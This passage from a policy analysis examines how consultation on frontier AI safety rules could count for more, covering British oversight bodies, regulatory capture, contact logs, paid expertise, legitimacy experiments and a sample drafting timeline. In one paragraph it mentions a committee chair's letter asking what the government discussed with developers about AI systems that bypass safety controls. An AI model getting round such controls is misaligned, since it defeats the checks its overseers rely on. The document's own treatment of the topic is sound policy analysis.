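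The arrangement could affect a future law in two opposite ways. Officials who run their own tests depend less on what companies choose to tell them than the EPA did when it asked factories for emissions data, and they can tell ministers drafting the law whether a safeguard works. But the companies can end voluntary access, so ministers have a reason not to antagonise them until Parliament makes access compulsory. The committee's proposal for a legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

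None of this shows that developers have influenced a British rule through the institute. There was no text to influence until October, and finding out whether developers influenced the new clause would require records of who saw it before ministers tabled it.

Some of the contact between government and AI developers is public. The government has published short, non-binding agreements with several developers, and departments list the outside organisations that ministers and the most senior officials meet, usually with a few words on the subject. The institute also publishes some of its test results. Conversations between its researchers and a company's engineers do not normally appear in these records. In February 2024 a Lords committee urged ministers, in *Large language models and generative AI*, to guard against regulatory capture and to improve transparency at DSIT and the institute.

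Select committees have filled part of the gap by questioning people in public. On 13 October the business committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic describe the safety concerns that led them to leave. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about that evidence and about how they worked with the institute. The institute's staff appeared last. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) links to the recording. The developers had to answer their critics on the record, which a private meeting or a workshop for providers would not require.

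Another committee chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to Narayan in September to ask what the government had discussed with developers about AI systems that bypass safety controls. Her letter (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026) also raised the case of Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI and was chair of ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research. He had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards the government had put in place. Clifford's move does not show that Anthropic gained anything, though Dwidar and Thomas suggest that former officials may be most useful before a draft is published.

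## What would make consultation on frontier AI rules count for more?

Some proposals would bring people in before the drafters make their main choices, and others would make late comments harder to ignore. Nobody has tested any of them on frontier AI rules, and the evidence from other fields is thin. A log of contacts and marked-up drafts would cost little, but would mostly help groups that already know how to use them. Paying for expertise would probably do more, but it raises the awkward question of who chooses the recipients.

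### Asking about options first

A regulator can publish a short paper setting out the choices and invite views before it writes any rules. Officials may be more open to suggestions about how to define a frontier model if they don't already have a definition to defend.

Goodwin (2026), in *A People-centered, Power-conscious Regulatory Democracy Balancing Distributive Justice and Delivery Efficacy*, argues that agencies need different knowledge at different stages. The public can say early on which problems matter, and specialists can help later with costs and technology. Goodwin draws on the philosopher John Dewey, who wrote that the wearer of a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it.

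The image fits catastrophic AI risks less well, since few people have experienced them. Security researchers, biologists and developers' own staff are likely to give more useful early evidence. But the public has a good claim to be heard on how much risk is acceptable, which is partly a question of values. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put defining harms and acceptable risks first among the gaps it found in British law.

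Negotiated rulemaking is the best-studied form of early participation. An agency picks representatives of the affected interests and tries to agree a text with them before publishing a proposal. Congress adopted the procedure mainly to save time and money. Rossi and Stack (2023) review its record in *Representative Rulemaking*. Cary Coglianese found in 1997 that it had not shortened rulemaking or reduced lawsuits. Most participants thought the benefits exceeded the costs, but studies suggest that the proposals favoured the dominant parties in the negotiations. Taking part also required more resources than sending a comment, which is hardest on small groups.

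Early rounds could therefore mostly serve people who are already organised, as the open invitation on the Volcker rule did. Officials can reduce this problem by seeking out the missing groups. Before it began work on forest-management rules in 1992, the Forest Service held meetings to hear from forest users, Native American communities, state and local officials, and scientists. These meetings illustrate the method but don't prove that it changed the rules.

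Rossi and Stack would make such outreach routine through a "representation floor". An agency would state at the start which interests it expected to hear from, and report in the final rule whether it had. Judges could then compare the result with the agency's standard. The paperwork would be modest, but an agency could set a standard it was sure to meet.

### Logging every contact

Murphy (2012), in *Enhancing the Role of Public Interest Organizations in Rulemaking via Pre-Notice Transparency*, asked John Walke, an air pollution lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, which single change would help him most. Walke wanted prompt, searchable online disclosure of attempts to influence a rule before it was proposed. With such disclosure, a campaign group could learn, while there was still time to reply, that a company had called a test impractical.

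Murphy compared the policies of four federal agencies and found that each left a gap before the proposal:

| Agency | What it disclosed in 2012 | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | Written comments and significant new facts, once it had proposed a rule | Most earlier contacts |
| Federal Communications Commission | Contacts after a proposal, which the outsider had to record | Contacts during an earlier inquiry |
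| Department of Transportation | Contacts after a proposal, and earlier ones that had helped to shape it | Earlier contacts, until the proposal appeared |
| Department of Energy | Contacts after the first formal public step | Calls that its own staff made to gather facts |

Murphy would have agencies start the log when they put a rule on their internal agenda. If that proved too burdensome, they could log only written messages, though he accepts that companies would then learn to avoid putting some things in writing.

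Publishing logs of regulators' meetings is unlikely to balance access on its own. Regulators disclosed their meetings on the Volcker rule, and most were still with financial companies. Murphy also calls it "a very big assumption" that public interest groups would have the resources to act on what they read. An agency's log would not include drafts that companies send to legislators, such as Anthropic's leaked bill.

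Drafters need facts that only companies have, and the appeals court in Washington gave this as one reason for allowing private contacts in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). A public log would still allow these contacts but could make them less frank. An engineer may hesitate to tell officials that a safeguard often fails if competitors can read about it the next day.

Some safety information should stay secret, because a published account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could help someone else do the same. But the company's name, the date, the provision it discussed and the change it wanted are rarely dangerous. Officials could publish those details and withhold the test results, much as the Federal Communications Commission has separate arrangements for confidential filings. An independent specialist could then check the withheld results.

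### Marked versions and a second round

A regulator could publish each version of a code with every change marked and explained. This would take little extra work, because the drafters already know what they changed. Goodwin proposes two formal statements describing how public participation affected the text, one with the proposal and one with the final rule. Both would go into the record that a court reviews.

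Published reasons for changes are not enough without a text that marks them, since the drafters of the EU code described some concessions as clarifications. Somebody also has to enforce disclosure. A 1993 executive order requires disclosure of the changes White House reviewers suggest to rules, but *Sidelining the Public*, by Bernstein, Staszewski and Wagner, cites a study that found public information about this supervision "surprisingly rare".

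If the text changes greatly, a second round lets people respond to the new material. Rossi and Stack also favour further rounds when important groups were missing from the first, though they do not measure what the extra rounds achieve. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that courts could instead relax the logical outgrowth test. That would make it easier to add a tougher duty that a safety group had asked for, but also a loophole that nobody had a chance to criticise. A short second round, limited to the changed passages, would allow the tougher duty and let people object to the loophole.

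Extra rounds of consultation take time. Caputo's *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes a recent change to the American limit on fine soot in the air. Changing that one number took three years, and the agency had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page preamble. Delay is more serious for frontier AI. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that rapid progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now emerge while companies are still developing a model.

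Comment periods need not take long. The three written rounds on the EU code lasted 60 days in total, a quarter of the time between the first draft and the final code. Most of the rest was drafting and negotiation. A three-week round on the last changes would have lengthened the schedule by less than a tenth.

A consultation is useless if people have too little time to respond. In November 2025 the US trade representative's office gave people one day to comment on suspending trade measures against China, according to Bernstein and colleagues. The notice appeared in the *Federal Register* three days after the deadline. When a risk is urgent, a regulator can impose a temporary duty first and consult afterwards. The duty should have an expiry date, because American agencies have often left interim rules in place without issuing a final version.

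### Paying for expertise and reserving seats

Rossi and Stack cite research by Michael Sant'Ambrogio and Glen Staszewski showing that nearly a third of the rules federal agencies proposed in 2018 drew no comments. Frontier AI rules attract more attention, but few charities can afford an engineer who understands model evaluations.

Rossi and Stack propose that agencies hold a contest to choose a group to speak for an interest that is usually absent. The group would serve for perhaps three to five years and lose its status if it failed to comment on a relevant rule. A long term would let it build knowledge and talk to officials before the next proposal. Bernstein and colleagues would consider paying public interest groups that do this work well. Several states already compensate some participants in agency cases.

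Nobody has shown that paying for comments changes rules. It is plausible, because technical comments are linked to success in financial regulation, but only a randomised trial could settle the question.

An agency that pays its critics may seem to be buying them off, and if it chooses which critics to fund, it can avoid the most troublesome. In the United States, Congress would probably have to authorise funding for an outside advocate. Legislators could also create a permanent public advocate with its own budget. Goodwin describes the EXPERTS Act, a bill in Congress that would set up such an office to help individuals and underrepresented groups comment.

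AI tools could replace some of this paid help. Caputo argues that they could let the public question large official records at a much lower cost. A small charity could ask a model to find every place where a draft relies on a developer's own figures. But companies can use the same tools to produce more pages, and Goodwin thinks AI could worsen the practice of overwhelming agencies with documents. No tool can find test results that a developer hasn't published. Groups might also be uneasy about relying on a model made by one of the companies they want regulated.

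Another option is to reserve seats for independent experts on the body that advises the drafters. Some American agencies already reserve seats for patients or Native American tribes. At EU agencies, advisory committees often had a better balance of interests than open consultations. However, Rossi and Stack report that in the United States, courts do little to enforce the legal requirement of balance, few committees comment on rules, and people with industry support still fill many of the seats.

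Governments can also abolish advisory committee seats. The second Trump administration has eliminated about 160 advisory committees, according to Bernstein and colleagues, and many of those that Congress created have stopped meeting or have no members left.

For a frontier AI code, the seats would be most useful if they came with access to confidential evidence. If a developer told the drafters that a test was impractical, an independent evaluator with a seat could ask to see the evidence. Fees and security checks for a few specialists would cost little, but finding the specialists would be harder because the field is so small. Members should at least declare their interests and say whether they are negotiating for a job.

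### What late comments do when the text stays the same

Comments on a full draft are well suited to catching errors because people can check the exact wording. For example, business groups asked about a gap in the proposed federal reporting rule for frontier developers.

Comments also create a record for use in court. Murphy thinks American notice-and-comment now serves almost no other purpose, because agencies make most of their decisions earlier. The record mainly helps people who can afford to sue, which is why industry groups fill it with technical material. A safety group with good lawyers could do the same on a smaller scale, though it would have much less opportunity under a voluntary code.

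A third use is to warn legislators that an agency is departing from what they wanted, which political scientists compare to a fire alarm. Rossi and Stack point out that if only industry takes part, legislators will hear many false alarms and miss some real problems. Frontier AI has active campaign groups and plenty of press coverage, so the alarm probably works better there than for an obscure pollution rule. But legislators have to be able to act on the warning. They could do little more than complain about the EU code, which no parliament had to approve.

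Consultation may also give a rule legitimacy, meaning that people accept the decision as a proper use of power even if they dislike it. Researchers have run experiments on public opinion to test whether it does.

### Would people wait longer for a say?

In *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, Feinstein and Walters reported two experiments with 5,805 Americans in 2026. In the first, about 4,000 people read that the Federal Aviation Administration was considering raising the retirement age for airline pilots from 65 to 75. The researchers randomly varied the procedure the agency would follow. Participants rated the agency from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including fairness, accountability and trustworthiness.

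| Procedure | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The agency decides alone | 4.42 |
| It invites comments on its proposal | 4.57 |
| An official public advocate comments | 4.75 |
| A panel of ordinary people discusses the options and votes | 4.76 |
| It invites comments and seeks out missing groups | 4.88 |
| Airlines, unions, safety advocates and passengers try to agree a decision | 4.88 |
| The same groups try to agree a proposal, then the agency invites comments | 5.05 |

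Ordinary notice-and-comment gained only 0.15 points, which chance could explain. The best procedure gained 0.63 points, about half a standard deviation, which is a substantial effect for a few sentences of text. Trump and Harris voters gave similar answers.

In the second experiment, 1,800 people each made six choices between pairs of procedures that also differed in how long they took. The added delays ranged from 4 to 102 months, based on the length of the agency's past rulemakings. People chose procedures with a 4-month delay 57% of the time and those with a 102-month delay 35% of the time. On average, they preferred a process with ordinary comments to a fast one without comments as long as the delay was under about 51 months. They still preferred seeking out missing groups at 102 months, but preferred a panel of ordinary people only up to about 25 months.

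This is good evidence that Americans like the idea of participation, but weaker evidence that they would accept delay in a frontier AI rule, because keeping the pilots' retirement age unchanged for another two years puts nobody in obvious new danger. The participants were also better educated than the country as a whole, and the researchers told them about procedures that most people never hear of. Feinstein and Walters acknowledge that they can't say whether the effects would last or raise trust in government overall.

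People may also have been responding to influence more than to consultation. Under the best-rated procedure, the outside groups could write the proposal themselves if they agreed. People who read only that the agency had invited comments had no reason to think the comments would matter, and their ratings hardly rose. Feinstein and Walters cite European studies in which support fell when governments departed from a citizens' panel's recommendations, although giving reasons restored some of it. A regulator that consults on a finished code only to look legitimate could therefore lose support if people notice.

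### A timeline for an imagined code

The early stage of a future British code may already have begun. The AI Security Institute says it is working with developers and others on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", though it is not trying to impose requirements on developers. A log of contacts would leave out this work if it began only when a minister announced a code.

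Suppose a regulator has 40 weeks to write a safety code for frontier developers. It has to decide which models to cover, when to require outside evaluation and what companies must disclose.

| Weeks | Stage | Threshold | Outside evaluation | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Options paper open to all; contact log begins | Computing power, tested abilities or both | Whether to require it, and who pays | What the public sees and what only the regulator sees |
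| 7 to 18 | Drafting, with independent experts at developer workshops | Which tests are reliable | How many qualified evaluators exist | Which details would help an attacker |
| 19 to 26 | Comments on the full draft | The exact number | Length of access, exemptions | Deadlines and redactions |
| 27 to 32 | Revision; marked text and reasons published | Drafters decide | Drafters decide | Drafters decide |
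| 33 to 35 | Comments on changed passages only | Errors in a new number | Loopholes in a new exemption | Loopholes in new redaction rules |
| 36 to 40 | Final checks and publication | Corrections only | Corrections only | Corrections only |

Suppose a biologist can show that a model trained with a third of the proposed computing power threshold gives the same dangerous help as a larger one. In week 4, that evidence could persuade the drafters to define frontier models by what they can do. By week 22, they have built the rest of the code around computing power, so the biologist is more likely to win a lower threshold or an extra clause. In week 34, the evidence counts only if the threshold is among the changed passages.

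An evaluation company could object in week 10 when a developer says nobody is qualified to test its models. In week 22 it could ask for 20 days of access instead of 10. In week 34 it might notice that a new exemption for "similar" models would cover nearly every update.

A campaign group could argue in week 4 that companies should publish full safety reports. If the drafters choose summaries instead, the group can still point out in week 22 that the redaction clause would let a company remove an evaluator's conclusions. The drafters could then fix the clause without reopening the choice between full reports and summaries.

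The options paper and the second round add nine weeks to a process that would otherwise take 31. If the regulator cannot wait that long, it could require companies to report serious incidents from week 1, under a temporary rule that expires in week 52. It should also promise not to remove any obligation after week 35 without reopening comments. Otherwise the drafters could make the largest cuts in the last five weeks, when outsiders can no longer comment.
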